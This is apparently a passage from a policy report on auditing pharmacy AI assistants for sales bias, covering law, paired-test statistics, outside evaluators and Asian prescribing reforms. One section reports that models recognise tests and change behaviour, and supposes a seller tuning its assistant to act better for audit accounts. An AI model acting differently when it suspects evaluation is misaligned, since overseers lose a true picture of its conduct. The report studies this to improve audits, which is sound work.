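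Consumer-protection law applies more widely, because federal and state laws ban deceptive business practices regardless of who pays for the product. In December 2025, forty-two attorneys general warned AI companies that they may be liable under existing state laws for what their chatbots do. A seller whose assistant called itself independent, or invented a benefit, would be an obvious target for enforcement. But an assistant that always picks the more profitable of two suitable tablets says nothing false, and its owner could argue that customers of a pharmacy's app know who runs it.

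### Duties in the European Union

EU law treats the promotion of medicines more strictly. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's code on medicines, bans advertising prescription medicines to the public. Advertisements for other medicines may not suggest that seeing a doctor is unnecessary, in particular by offering a diagnosis. A pharmacy's AI assistant that diagnoses heartburn and then recommends a tablet comes close to what this rule forbids. But the rule applies only to advertising, and a company can describe the same reply as an answer to a customer's question.

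The EU's AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. An assistant that only suggests cold remedies might fall into neither group. The high-risk duties are also mainly about safety and fundamental rights, so a seller could meet them even if its assistant favoured the tablets with the highest profit margin.

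The EU has also updated its product-liability rules to cover software, including AI. *Beyond Automation* cautions that their effect will depend on how each country implements them, and that product defects and medical negligence remain separate legal questions. A patient injured by a seller's AI assistant may therefore have to work out whether the software or the doctor who approved its advice was at fault.

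## Auditing an assistant for sales bias

A regulator can act against biased advice only if someone can show the bias. A single recommendation is usually defensible, so auditors have to compare many answers with those the assistant would have given if its owner had nothing to sell.

### What each kind of audit can find

Anyone with an account can run a paired test by giving the assistant the same case twice and changing only whether the owner can profit. The test costs little and needs no help from the company. But it checks only the text of the answers, and it misses a bias that the assistant applies to everybody, including users who can't buy.

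Simulated patients can follow the live service through to checkout and see which pack size the app has already selected, whether it offers a subscription and whether the pharmacist asks any questions. But at 20 minutes a visit, detecting a large bias takes 160 hours (480 visits), and detecting a small one can take 6,000 hours (18,000 visits). Testers who request a prescription medicine also have to give a doctor a false history, which may be illegal without a regulator's permission.

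Auditors with access to the company can read the system prompt, the ranking rules, the training reward and the results of A/B tests. They might find a weight on profit margin, a bonus for purchases, or a version that the company dropped even though patients rated it higher. Documents alone don't show how much any of these matters. Auditors who can also run the system could set the margin weight to zero, repeat the same cases and count how many recommendations change. Inspection is least likely to find faults that nobody wrote down, such as a licensed model's tendency to suggest too many medicines. The company could also hand over the wrong prompt, so auditors should check that it produces the same answers as the live assistant.

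Monitoring compares what patients receive with clinical guidelines and with what independent providers give similar patients. It covers every sale, so it can detect a bias as small as the one in Practice Fusion's pain alert, including bias caused by page design or lenient human reviewers. Similar patients are hard to find, since many people open a pharmacy's app because they already want a medicine. The choice between equivalent tablets is easiest to monitor because it doesn't depend on why the patient needed one. To judge whether patients needed a medicine at all, clinicians would have to read a sample of conversations without knowing which company they came from.

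The outside test is cheap enough to run every month, and a suspicious result could give a regulator grounds to demand the company's files.

### A paired test of a pharmacy's assistant

Suppose auditors want to know whether a pharmacy's assistant gives different advice when the pharmacy can make a sale. Clinicians with no tie to the pharmacy write 300 cases and agree on the right advice for each before the test begins. In 100 cases, such as a mild cold, the guidelines call for no medicine. In another 100, such as a month of heartburn, a medicine is reasonable and several equivalent products exist. The last 100 contain a warning sign, such as heartburn with trouble swallowing.

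Each case ends with one of two sentences. In both, the user is away from home, but in one the shop delivers there and they can order whatever they need, while in the other it doesn't and they will have to buy locally. This is a stricter test than the buy-elsewhere script used with doctors, because the user isn't choosing to avoid the shop and so reveals little about their thrift or trust. If the company cooperates, auditors can instead keep the user's words identical and disconnect the catalogue and checkout.

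The auditors record four outcomes:

- *Any medicine.* Whether the answer recommends one.
- *Price.* What the recommended course costs compared with the cheapest equivalent. Auditors should take both prices from one outside list, because the app may not show its own prices where it can't deliver.
- *Owner's product.* Whether the answer names the pharmacy's own brand.
- *Referral.* Whether the answer sends a user with a warning sign to a doctor.

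Auditors should report the average cost of recommended medicines per user, counting an answer with no medicine as zero, as well as the average price of the medicines recommended. If the chance of a sale led the assistant to add cheap, unnecessary tablets, the average price would fall even though its advice had got worse.

Auditors should choose one main outcome in advance, such as whether the assistant recommends any medicine in cases that need none. If they test four independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

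Every conversation starts afresh, and a script supplies the answers to the assistant's follow-up questions. The auditors run the two versions of a case within minutes of each other, in random order, so that an update to the assistant is unlikely to affect only one. The people who grade the answers don't see the sentence about delivery. The auditors also run the cases on an assistant they have instructed to push sales. If the test finds no bias there, the test is faulty. In the first attempt to replicate the flight experiment, for example, silent errors hid most of the steering.

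### How many answers the test needs

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If the assistant recommends a medicine in a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of answers when the pharmacy can't sell and *p*<sub>2</sub> when it can, each version needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

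independent answers, where 7.85 reflects the two error rates. The last column below assumes 500,000 consultations a day, as at JD Health, and the same shift in all of them.

| Share of answers that recommend a medicine | Independent answers per version | Extra recommendations per day |
|---|---|---|
| 35% → 47.6% | 240 | 63,000 |
| 35% → 40% | 1,500 | 25,000 |
| 35% → 37% | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 35% → 36% | 36,000 | 5,000 |

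The top row shows the shift that labelled advertisements caused in the experiment with 12 models. An audit designed to detect a shift that large, with 240 answers per version, would detect the two-point shift only about 7% of the time. A pharmacy could easily pass it while its assistant made 10,000 extra recommendations a day. Even if both versions recommended a medicine in 35% of 240 answers, the true difference could be as large as eight points, so auditors should publish the margin of error with the verdict.

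Repeating a case usually adds less information than writing a new one. If a model always answers a case the same way, the repeats add nothing. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per case and *ρ* measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In a paired test, which compares two versions of each case, *ρ* measures how alike the differences between the versions are. With 20 cases, 12 repeats and *ρ* = 0.5, 240 answers provide as much information as about 37 independent ones. Even unlimited repeats of those 20 cases would provide only as much as 40. The advertisement experiment drew its very large number of responses from only 33 cases, so its results are very precise for those cases but much less precise for medicine in general.

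Pairing, which means putting each case to the assistant both with and without the chance of a sale, can save a lot of work. Suppose the chance of a sale makes the assistant add a medicine in 3% of cases and drop one in 1%, and its answer stays the same in the rest. About 780 cases, each put once in each version, would be enough to detect this net rise of two percentage points. The saving disappears if the assistant's answers vary at random between conversations, because the random changes obscure the ones the sale causes.

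### TourMart, an audit for travel agents

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes a similar audit for AI travel agents that earn commissions. One model plays the agent and writes a message recommending a travel package, with instructions to maximise the platform's commission. A second model plays the traveller and scores how well the package seems to fit, how risky and urgent it seems, and how trustworthy the message seems. A fixed formula subtracts the package's price from its value, adjusts the result for these scores by at most 5% of the traveller's budget, and determines whether the traveller accepts. Liu then compares how often the traveller accepts with this message and with a bare template giving the price, commission rate and extras.

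Across 143 pairs, a traveller played by a Qwen model accepted 56.6% of packages after the sales message and 49.0% after the template, a difference of 7.7 points. In 12 pairs the traveller accepted only after the sales message, and in one pair only after the template, a split that is unlikely to be due to chance. With a Llama model as the traveller, the difference was 3.5 points and came from only five pairs, too few to pass the statistical test Liu had chosen in advance. A larger sample of 270 pairs gave a difference of 3.0 points and did pass.

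The main result comes from 143 pairs that were all close calls, which Liu selected because a message could tip them. Liu suggests that a compliance report could quote this result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions, but that would be misleading. If close calls made up a tenth of sessions and messages had no effect on the rest, the true figure would be below one per 100. Both messages also recommended the same package, so the audit couldn't detect an agent that picked a more profitable hotel, which is the most obvious way to steer. The 7.7 points also include whatever effect a friendly paragraph would have without any commission, because the comparison is with a template.

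The travel agent also failed one of Liu's own quality checks, which allowed refusals and hedged replies in at most 20% of messages. The agent's rate was 55.9%, yet the main results are based on its messages. No human traveller took part. The study shows that an auditor can measure steering, but its measurement is weak evidence about any real travel site.

A medical version could keep the pairing but replace the formula for value with clinicians' judgment of what the patient needs. Auditors would compare the assistant with a copy that has nothing to sell and is free to recommend any product or none. They would have to include close calls in about the same proportion as real users bring, or weight the results to match. They would also need some real people to read the answers, since a model playing a patient may be easier or harder to persuade than a real patient.

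### Models that suspect a test

An audit is of little use if the assistant behaves better whenever it detects one. Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often recognise that they are being tested, guess at the test's purpose and occasionally change their behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

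Auditors of Chinese platforms face the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that can recognise tests.

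A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. A correct description of what the test measured improved the results a lot, while an incorrect one made them much worse.

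peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a larger effect. A one-line notice that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The notice also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

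If that is right, auditors should worry more about hiding a test's purpose than about hiding that it is a test. A question about commissions reveals the purpose, while an ordinary complaint with a remark about delivery probably doesn't. Pairing doesn't solve this problem, because if the prompts look like a test of sales bias, the assistant might hold back in both versions and show no difference.

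The company might also recognise the testers. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them. A seller could similarly program its assistant to give less biased advice to accounts that describe hundreds of illnesses and never buy anything.

### Changing assistants and private records

JD Health's Dr. Da Wei retains its users' health records, so a new account may get different advice than a regular customer's account would. Auditors could ask real customers to try the test cases on the assistant, but an invented illness might then stay in a customer's record and distort later advice. It would be safer to set up test accounts, give them a plausible history over several months, and assign them to the two versions at random.

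A company can change its assistant at any time and may run several versions at once. An audit describes only the versions running at the time, so auditors need to repeat it. They also need new cases each time, because a company could train its assistant on the old ones.

Many services' terms forbid automated use or false accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to break websites' terms to test for discrimination would not be committing a crime under the main US anti-hacking law. A company can still close their accounts and might sue them for breach of contract. Auditors acting for a regulator would be much safer.

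Inspection and monitoring raise a privacy problem, because conversations about health can identify a patient even without the patient's name. The auditors could run their analysis on the company's computers and take away only totals. They would then depend on the company to supply complete records, but they could check for gaps by looking for their own test conversations in the data.

### How AI developers treated outside evaluators in 2026

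No medicine seller seems to have given outsiders this kind of access, but two large AI developers began to do so in late 2026. Although the outside evaluators look for dangers such as deception and sabotage, not sales bias, their contracts show what a pharmacy's auditor would have to negotiate.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026) but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

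A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under protocols that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Two of the four published their terms, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further details of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

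| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Non-public information, and any result about models that only OpenAI uses | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
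| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | Which access it requested and OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm what staff had said |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Mowshowitz both judge that the pilots fall short of the promise.

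Generous access doesn't guarantee an informative report. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid because what companies regard as crucial trade secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a risk. The overlap would be worse at a pharmacy, where supplier prices and data on which page layouts sell best are both trade secrets and the main evidence of bias. A contract could let the pharmacy hide its supplier prices but not the size of the bias the auditors measured.

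Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks in the procedures around it. Tests of a pharmacy's finished assistant would likewise miss the risk created when the company keeps whichever version sells more medicine. The pharmacy's auditor would therefore need to see how the company makes decisions, but in some respects it would need less access than embedded evaluators, since it could do most of its work without the model's weights.

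### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. An unpaid auditor avoids the most obvious pressure but can still want to be invited back, and Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027. Few organisations could audit dozens of pharmacies without being paid.

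Whether an auditor is paid may matter less than who controls the payment. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues gave some factories a randomly chosen pollution auditor instead of letting them hire their own. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes checked their readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Pharmacies could likewise pay a levy into a fund that a regulator uses to hire auditors.

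### Who could require an audit

Existing law mostly bans steering without specifying how to measure it. Liu reviews the EU's Digital Services Act, American advertising guidance and China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and finds that none sets a quantitative test. The closest precedent is in finance, where EU law requires brokers to get clients the best available result on a trade and to have evidence that they did. The Digital Services Act requires independent yearly audits of platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but few pharmacies are that large.

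Pharmacy regulators seem best placed to require audits, because a pharmacy needs a licence to operate and a regulator could make an audit a condition of that licence. China's drug regulator, which already restricts how online pharmacies use AI, could also ask them to test their assistants for sales bias. That would cover the tablets and supplements that its prescription rules leave out. A state that lets an AI system renew prescriptions, as Utah does, can include the tests in its agreement with the company.

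Consumer-protection agencies usually act after harm has occurred, but they can demand documents. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of wrongdoing, and its settlements often require years of outside assessments. Practice Fusion had to accept an independent review, which led to a dispute over access and unpaid expenses. An auditor's contract should therefore set the terms for access and expenses before the work begins.

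Insurers have a financial reason to check assistants for sales bias, because they pay for many of the medicines. They also hold the claims records and could refuse to reimburse purchases made through an unaudited assistant. In China, where some of JD Health's customers can pay through their medical insurance, the insurance authorities could ask for an audit in return for covering those purchases. Insurers would have less reason to check advice about medicines that patients buy with their own money, such as heartburn tablets, so oversight of those sales would still depend on pharmacy and consumer regulators.

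## Separating advice from sales

An audit can find bias only after patients have received the advice. Several governments in East Asia tried to remove the reason for bias by taking away doctors' profit on the medicines they prescribed. Taiwan and South Korea adopted separation of prescribing and dispensing, a rule that whoever prescribes a medicine may not profit from selling it. Japan used fees to persuade doctors to stop selling medicines, and China made public hospitals sell them at cost. These reforms are evidence of how the owner of a medical business responds to losing its income from medicines, but they can't show how an AI assistant would respond, because the prescribers were all human.

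### Taiwan's on-site pharmacists

In the 1990s, doctors in Taiwan gave out drugs at about 97% of outpatient visits. By unofficial estimates, their profit was half of what the national insurance paid for the drugs. In March 1997 the government began to ban clinics from dispensing drugs, first in Taipei and Kaohsiung and a year later in Chiayi and Taichung. It raised the consultation fee by about 80 US cents to make up for the lost income. After doctors protested, it also let any clinic that hired a pharmacist keep selling medicines.

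Two other cities, Hsinchu and Tainan, did not yet have the rule and serve as a comparison. The table covers the three months before and the three months after the rule began.

| Clinics | Visits without a prescription, before | After | Drug spending per visit, relative to the comparison cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pharmacist, Taipei and Kaohsiung | 4.7% | 20.9% | down 12% |
| No pharmacist, Chiayi and Taichung | 3.9% | 32.6% | down 36% |
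| Own pharmacist, Taipei and Kaohsiung | 1.6% | 3.2% | no significant change |
| Own pharmacist, Chiayi and Taichung | 1.8% | 3.4% | no significant change |

Clinics that lost the profit from selling medicine prescribed much less often, while those that kept it hardly changed. But nearly two-thirds of clinics kept it by hiring a pharmacist, so prescribing across the four cities barely fell. Hiring a pharmacist is worthwhile only if a clinic sells enough medicine to cover the salary. Among clinics with at least 2,000 visits a month, 94% had a pharmacist, compared with 8% of those with fewer than 400.

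The comparison is weaker because clinics chose whether to hire a pharmacist. The doctors most interested in selling medicine probably hired one, and nobody knows what they would have done without that option. Total spending per visit did not fall measurably, because higher consultation and dispensing fees offset most of the savings. Clinics did not seem to order more tests to replace the lost income.

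The effect looks much smaller over a longer period. In *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership*, Chen, Gertler and Yang (2013) followed the policy across Taiwan until the end of 2000, using clinics that already had a pharmacy as the comparison group. Drug spending fell by 5.2% at clinics that had started without a pharmacy, but close to 40% of those clinics then added one. Across all clinics, the policy cut drug spending by 1.7% and total spending by 0.5%. Chen and colleagues also found a slight increase in diagnostic tests, as the theory predicts when clinics can no longer profit from medicines but still can from tests.

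They estimate that doctors who own a pharmacy prescribe 7.6% more drugs, slightly above the 3–7% that the English and Swiss evidence supports. It is unclear why 35% of clinics in their data had a pharmacy before the rule, when almost none did in the data from the first four cities. Clinics in towns where the rule arrived late may have prepared for it by hiring early.

Clinics could also get around the rule by sending patients to a pharmacy they controlled. Chen, Chou and Hwang (2006), in *Application of concentration ratios to analyze the phenomenon of "next-door" pharmacy*, describe clinics that opened pharmacies under the same roof to avoid losing profit. *Adverse pharmaceutical payment incentives and providers' behaviour* (2007) looked for clinic-pharmacy pairs that did more than 70% of their prescription business with each other. After payment rules changed in 2002, pharmacies in such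 pairs filled almost 79% of prescriptions. An independent pharmacy beside a busy clinic would also fit this definition, so doctors probably owned fewer pharmacies than the figure suggests.

The exception for on-site pharmacists remained after the transition. *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that 52.1% of clinics employed a pharmacist in 2016. Clinics that used a next-door pharmacy could earn even more, because the government paid them one fee for releasing the prescription and another for filling it.

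### South Korea's ban and the doctors' strikes

South Korea went further in July 2000, when it barred doctors from selling medicines to outpatients and limited pharmacists, who had been free to prescribe, to dispensing. Clinics could not avoid the rule by hiring a pharmacist. However, the government let doctors keep selling some injected drugs, and *Consumption of pharmaceutical drugs in exception region of separation for drug prescribing* describes an exemption for regions with little health care.

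*Pharmaceutical reform and physician strikes in Korea* (Kwon, 2003) explains that drug profits had been a major source of income for South Korean doctors, and that drugmakers had competed by offering high margins rather than good drugs. Most of the country's doctors joined several large strikes in 2000, according to *Medicine and Society* (2004). The government responded by raising fees by 72% for outpatient consultations and fivefold for writing prescriptions, according to *Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides* (Kim and Ruger, 2008).

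The ban on physicians dispensing drugs began everywhere at once, so there is no region without it to compare. The best substitute is to compare illnesses, because antibiotics can help against bacteria but not against viruses. AHRQ's *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, a US government summary of the research, covers 50,999 episodes of illness at 1,372 clinics. The share of patients who received an antibiotic fell from 80.8% to 72.8% for viral illness, but only from 91.6% to 89.7% for bacterial illness.

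Doctors therefore cut back mostly where the drug was useless, as one would expect if profit had led them to prescribe in doubtful cases. But almost three-quarters of patients with a viral illness still got an antibiotic, even though their doctors no longer earned anything from selling it. Habit and patients' expectations may explain much of this remaining prescribing. Financial incentives may also have played a part, since Kim and Ruger describe foreign drugmakers giving doctors sizeable gifts and other non-cash benefits after the reform.

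A much larger fall came later, when the share of patients with colds and similar infections who received antibiotics dropped from 72.9% in 2002 to 42.7% in 2013, according to *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (2016). By then the government was also reviewing doctors' prescribing and publishing the results. It is unclear how much each policy contributed, but most of the overuse had continued under separation alone. Antibiotic resistance did not fall significantly over the same period.

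The reform did not make medicines cheaper. Kim and Ruger report that the average number of medicines per case fell from 6.09 in 1999 to 5.80 in 2001, while the cost of medicines per episode rose by 11.8%. In the year to March 2001, high-priced drugs rose from 26% to 34% of outpatient prescriptions at clinics and from 59% to 73% at large hospitals. Doctors could now prescribe brands that had earned them little without losing income, and they had no reason to save the insurer money.

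Hospitals also sold more services that national insurance did not cover and whose prices the government did not control. At general hospitals, the share of profit from these services rose from 19% to 26%. Theory predicts this kind of substitution, but there was no comparison group, so some of the increase may have happened anyway.

The same caution applies to the claim that the reform made health care more expensive. Outpatient insurance fees rose from 9.8 trillion won in 1999 to 12.9 trillion in 2001. That is about 15% a year, close to the average of 16% a year by which national medical spending grew between 1991 and 2005. In 1999 the government had also changed how it paid for drugs, and Chung and Kim argue in *Interest Groups' Influence over Drug Pricing Policy Reform in South Korea* that this change worsened the insurance budget.

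South Korea's law does not cover pharmacists who sell nonprescription medicines such as antacids and painkillers, though they are the sellers who most resemble a pharmacy's AI assistant. A pharmacist can still recommend an antacid to a customer with heartburn and then sell it. Other Korean rules limit the scale of such sales. A pharmacist may run only one pharmacy, chains are illegal, and nobody may sell medicines outside a pharmacy, according to *The Viability of Online Pharmacies in COVID-19 Era in Korea*. A company like JD Health could not operate under those rules, but patients also lose the convenience of ordering medicine from home.

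### Japan's gradual change in fees

Japan never forced its doctors to stop selling medicines. In 1974 the government raised the fee for writing a prescription from 100 yen to 500, which gave doctors more reason to send patients to an outside pharmacy. It later reduced the fees for dispensing in the clinic, and its repeated cuts to official drug prices shrank doctors' margins. Outside pharmacies filled about 12% of outpatient prescriptions in 1990 and about 75% in 2020.

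The slow approach avoided a confrontation like South Korea's, but its effect on prescribing is almost impossible to measure because the fees changed nationwide over several decades, while new drugs appeared and the population aged. Doctors who could still earn a good margin had a financial reason to keep dispensing, and Iizuka's studies found that the margin continued to influence which drugs they chose. Some other doctors set up "second pharmacies" that they controlled. Chen, Lee and colleagues report that these gradually disappeared after the government intervened in the 1990s, so a persistent regulator can close this loophole.

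### China's zero-markup policy

China let hospitals keep selling medicines but removed their profit on the sales. This zero-markup policy began in primary care in 2009, spread to county hospitals from 2012 and covered all urban public hospitals by late 2017. Governments raised fees for consultations, nursing and operations to replace part of the lost income. Hospitals could still mark up the raw herbs used in traditional Chinese medicine.

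The economists Hongmei Yi, Grant Miller and colleagues (2015) surveyed township health centres before and after the change. Income from drugs fell sharply, as the government intended, but inpatient care doubled. They found that the increase seemed to come more from the centres' own decisions than from patients' demand. An unnecessary hospital stay can easily cost a patient more than an unnecessary medicine, so in some places the reform may have replaced one kind of overtreatment with a worse one.

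County hospitals allow a better comparison because counties adopted the policy at different times. Hongqiao Fu, Ling Li and Winnie Yip (2018) compared hospitals in counties that had adopted it with hospitals in counties that had not yet. Spending on drugs fell, spending on services rose, and total spending did not change measurably. Part of the shift came from service fees that the government had deliberately raised. But hospitals also carried out more tests and used more medical supplies, which the higher fees do not explain.

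The policy doesn't apply to retail pharmacies, including online ones. If a patient takes a hospital's prescription to an app, the app is allowed to earn a markup that the hospital is not.

### China's dropped ban on platform sales

In May 2022 China's drug regulator proposed a much stricter rule for online platforms. Article 83 of its draft said that third-party platforms, which host other companies' shops, "shall not directly engage in online drug sale activities". Platforms such as JD Health's and Alibaba Health's would have had to stop competing with the pharmacies they hosted.

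JD Health's shares closed down 14.83% and Alibaba Health's 13.85% on 22 June, when investors noticed the draft, according to *Alibaba Health, JD Health Dive as China Mulls Banning E-Healthcare Providers* (Lin, 2022). A 15% fall looks small, given that JD Health's own pharmacy had brought in 85% of its revenue in 2021. Investors may have doubted that the ban would become law, or expected the companies to find a way around it. The pharmacy's thin margins may also have mattered, if most of JD Health's profit already came from merchants and advertisers.

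Analysts told Lin that the companies would probably respond to the ban by spinning off their pharmacies, and a subsidiary already ran JD Health's pharmacy. If the ban had required only a separate legal entity, the same shareholders would have kept profiting from both the advice and the sale.

The ban would also have addressed a different conflict of interest, which concerns platforms' competition with pharmacies rather than the quality of advice patients get. Lin describes the ban's purpose as protecting ordinary pharmacies from competition. Gu, You and colleagues, who are lawyers, point out that a platform has to police the pharmacies it hosts and can hardly do this impartially while competing with them.

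China dropped the ban. Its rules on online drug sales, issued in September 2022, did not mention it, and the government's final regulations, in force since 15 May 2026, do not include it. Article 45 requires platforms to employ pharmaceutical staff, check sellers' qualifications and monitor what they display and sell. In serious cases, a platform that fails to set up a proper quality system can be fined up to 2 million yuan, which is about 13 minutes of revenue for JD Health.

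Article 52 of the same regulations helps patients buy elsewhere by entitling them to take a medical institution's prescription to a retail pharmacy. It also encourages institutions and pharmacies to pass prescriptions on electronically. However, it doesn't stop an app from making its own pharmacy the easiest choice.

### American attempts to split pharmacies from insurers

In the United States, the dispute is mainly about pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers and employers. They decide which medicines a plan pays for and negotiate what pharmacies receive. Each of the three largest belongs to a group that also owns an insurer and pharmacies, so it can direct patients to the group's own pharmacies and set what rival pharmacies are paid.

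In April 2025 Arkansas passed Act 624, which bars pharmacy benefit managers from owning pharmacies in the state starting in January 2026. CVS, which owns both a benefit manager and a large pharmacy chain, said it would have to close 23 pharmacies there. A federal judge blocked the law in July 2025, finding that it probably discriminated against companies from other states and conflicted with the military's health programme. Arkansas appealed the ruling.

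Congress has the power to regulate trade between states, so a federal law would avoid the first objection. The Patients Before Monopolies Act, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley introduced in December 2024, would give insurers and benefit managers three years to sell their pharmacies. Benefit managers decide what a plan covers and don't diagnose anyone, so neither law was written for AI advisers. Both are still useful precedents because they would make a company sell its pharmacies to outsiders instead of moving them into another subsidiary.

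America's Stark Law of 1989, which predates Taiwan's law, has a similar loophole. It bars doctors from referring publicly insured patients to laboratories or scanning centres they own, but exempts services inside the doctor's own practice. Chen, Gertler and Yang cite figures showing that 27% of physician groups expanded in-office imaging over the following two decades. If a separation rule for AI advisers exempted "integrated" services, it would allow almost exactly the arrangement it is supposed to end.

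### Ways to separate an AI adviser from the sale

A government can partly separate advice from sales without breaking up the company, by changing what the company earns or what the assistant's developers are allowed to use.

| Option | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ownership | The owner's profit from the sale | Commissions or a long contract with one pharmacy |
| Internal firewall | Sales figures and margins from the assistant's instructions, training and testing | The company's overall interest in selling |
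| Flat fee unrelated to sales | Extra income from any particular recommendation | The wish to keep a client who profits from sales |
| Equal margins across equivalent drugs | The reason to prefer an expensive version | The reason to sell something rather than nothing |
| Prescriptions that any pharmacy can fill | The owner's certainty of getting the sale | Default buttons, and medicines sold without a prescription |
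| Adviser paid by an insurer or the state | All profit from selling | A possible gain from too little treatment |

Separate ownership removes more of the conflict of interest than the other remedies, if the law also bans payments between the separated companies. Otherwise a pharmacy could sell its assistant to an independent firm and then pay that firm for every customer the assistant sends. Such payments would at least leave records, as Purdue's payment to Practice Fusion did.

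An internal firewall is cheaper and much easier for sellers to accept. It would keep profit margins out of the system prompt and search ranking, prevent training from rewarding purchases, and exclude conversion rates from the tests used to choose which version stays online. An auditor could check each measure. But the seller's chief executive would still decide how much to spend on fixing an assistant that recommends too many tablets.

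In 2003 American regulators made ten large banks put a firewall between their share analysts and the investment bankers who sought business from the same companies. Ohad Kadan and colleagues (2009) found that analysts whose bank had such business were afterwards no longer more likely than others to recommend the company's shares, but were still reluctant to advise selling them. A pharmacy's firewall might similarly stop its AI assistant from favouring the most profitable tablet, but the assistant might still too rarely say that a patient needs none.

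A flat fee works best if the payer has no interest in sales, unlike Lilly when it paid its telehealth partners. A fee per consultation also rewards extra consultations. A fixed payment per member per year avoids this but may make the adviser too quick to end a conversation.

Equal margins address bias in the choice between similar drugs, where the theory predicts it will be strongest. A fixed margin per pack would still give a pharmacy a reason to sell smaller packs, as English dispensing practices seem to do, so the margin should depend on the number of days' treatment. Regulators would also need to know what the pharmacy paid for each drug. South Korea tried to remove hidden margins by reimbursing hospitals only for the actual purchase price, but Kim and Ruger report that discounting continued secretly.

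Letting patients fill a prescription anywhere is probably the easiest option to introduce, but Taiwan's next-door pharmacies suggest that patients may still use the one tied to the prescriber. An app can make its owner's pharmacy even more convenient by offering it at the press of a button. The right to choose would be more effective if the app had to show prices at several pharmacies with none selected in advance. To affect sales of antacids and supplements, the rule would have to cover every medicine the assistant recommends, not only prescriptions.

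Combining a firewall with equal margins would leave the company little reason or means to favour an expensive tablet, and would cost much less than a break-up. The company would still have an interest in selling something, so this combination suits an assistant that mostly helps people choose between products they already want. The case for separate ownership or an outside payer is much stronger when the assistant decides whether people are ill enough to need treatment.

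### A payer that gains from too little treatment

An adviser paid by an insurer has the opposite conflict of interest, and it can be larger. JD Health keeps about 12 yuan before delivery costs when it sells a medicine for 100 yuan. An insurer that covers the whole price saves 100 yuan if the patient goes without it.

Suppose an adviser values a yuan of benefit to the patient twice as much as a yuan of its owner's money (*a* = 2 in the earlier model). If the seller owns it, it recommends the medicine even to patients who would be up to 6 yuan worse off. If the insurer owns it, it recommends the medicine only to patients who would gain more than 50 yuan. Some of that restraint is reasonable, since the insurer's customers pay for the medicine through their premiums. But patients would have no way to tell reasonable thrift from advice against medicine they needed.

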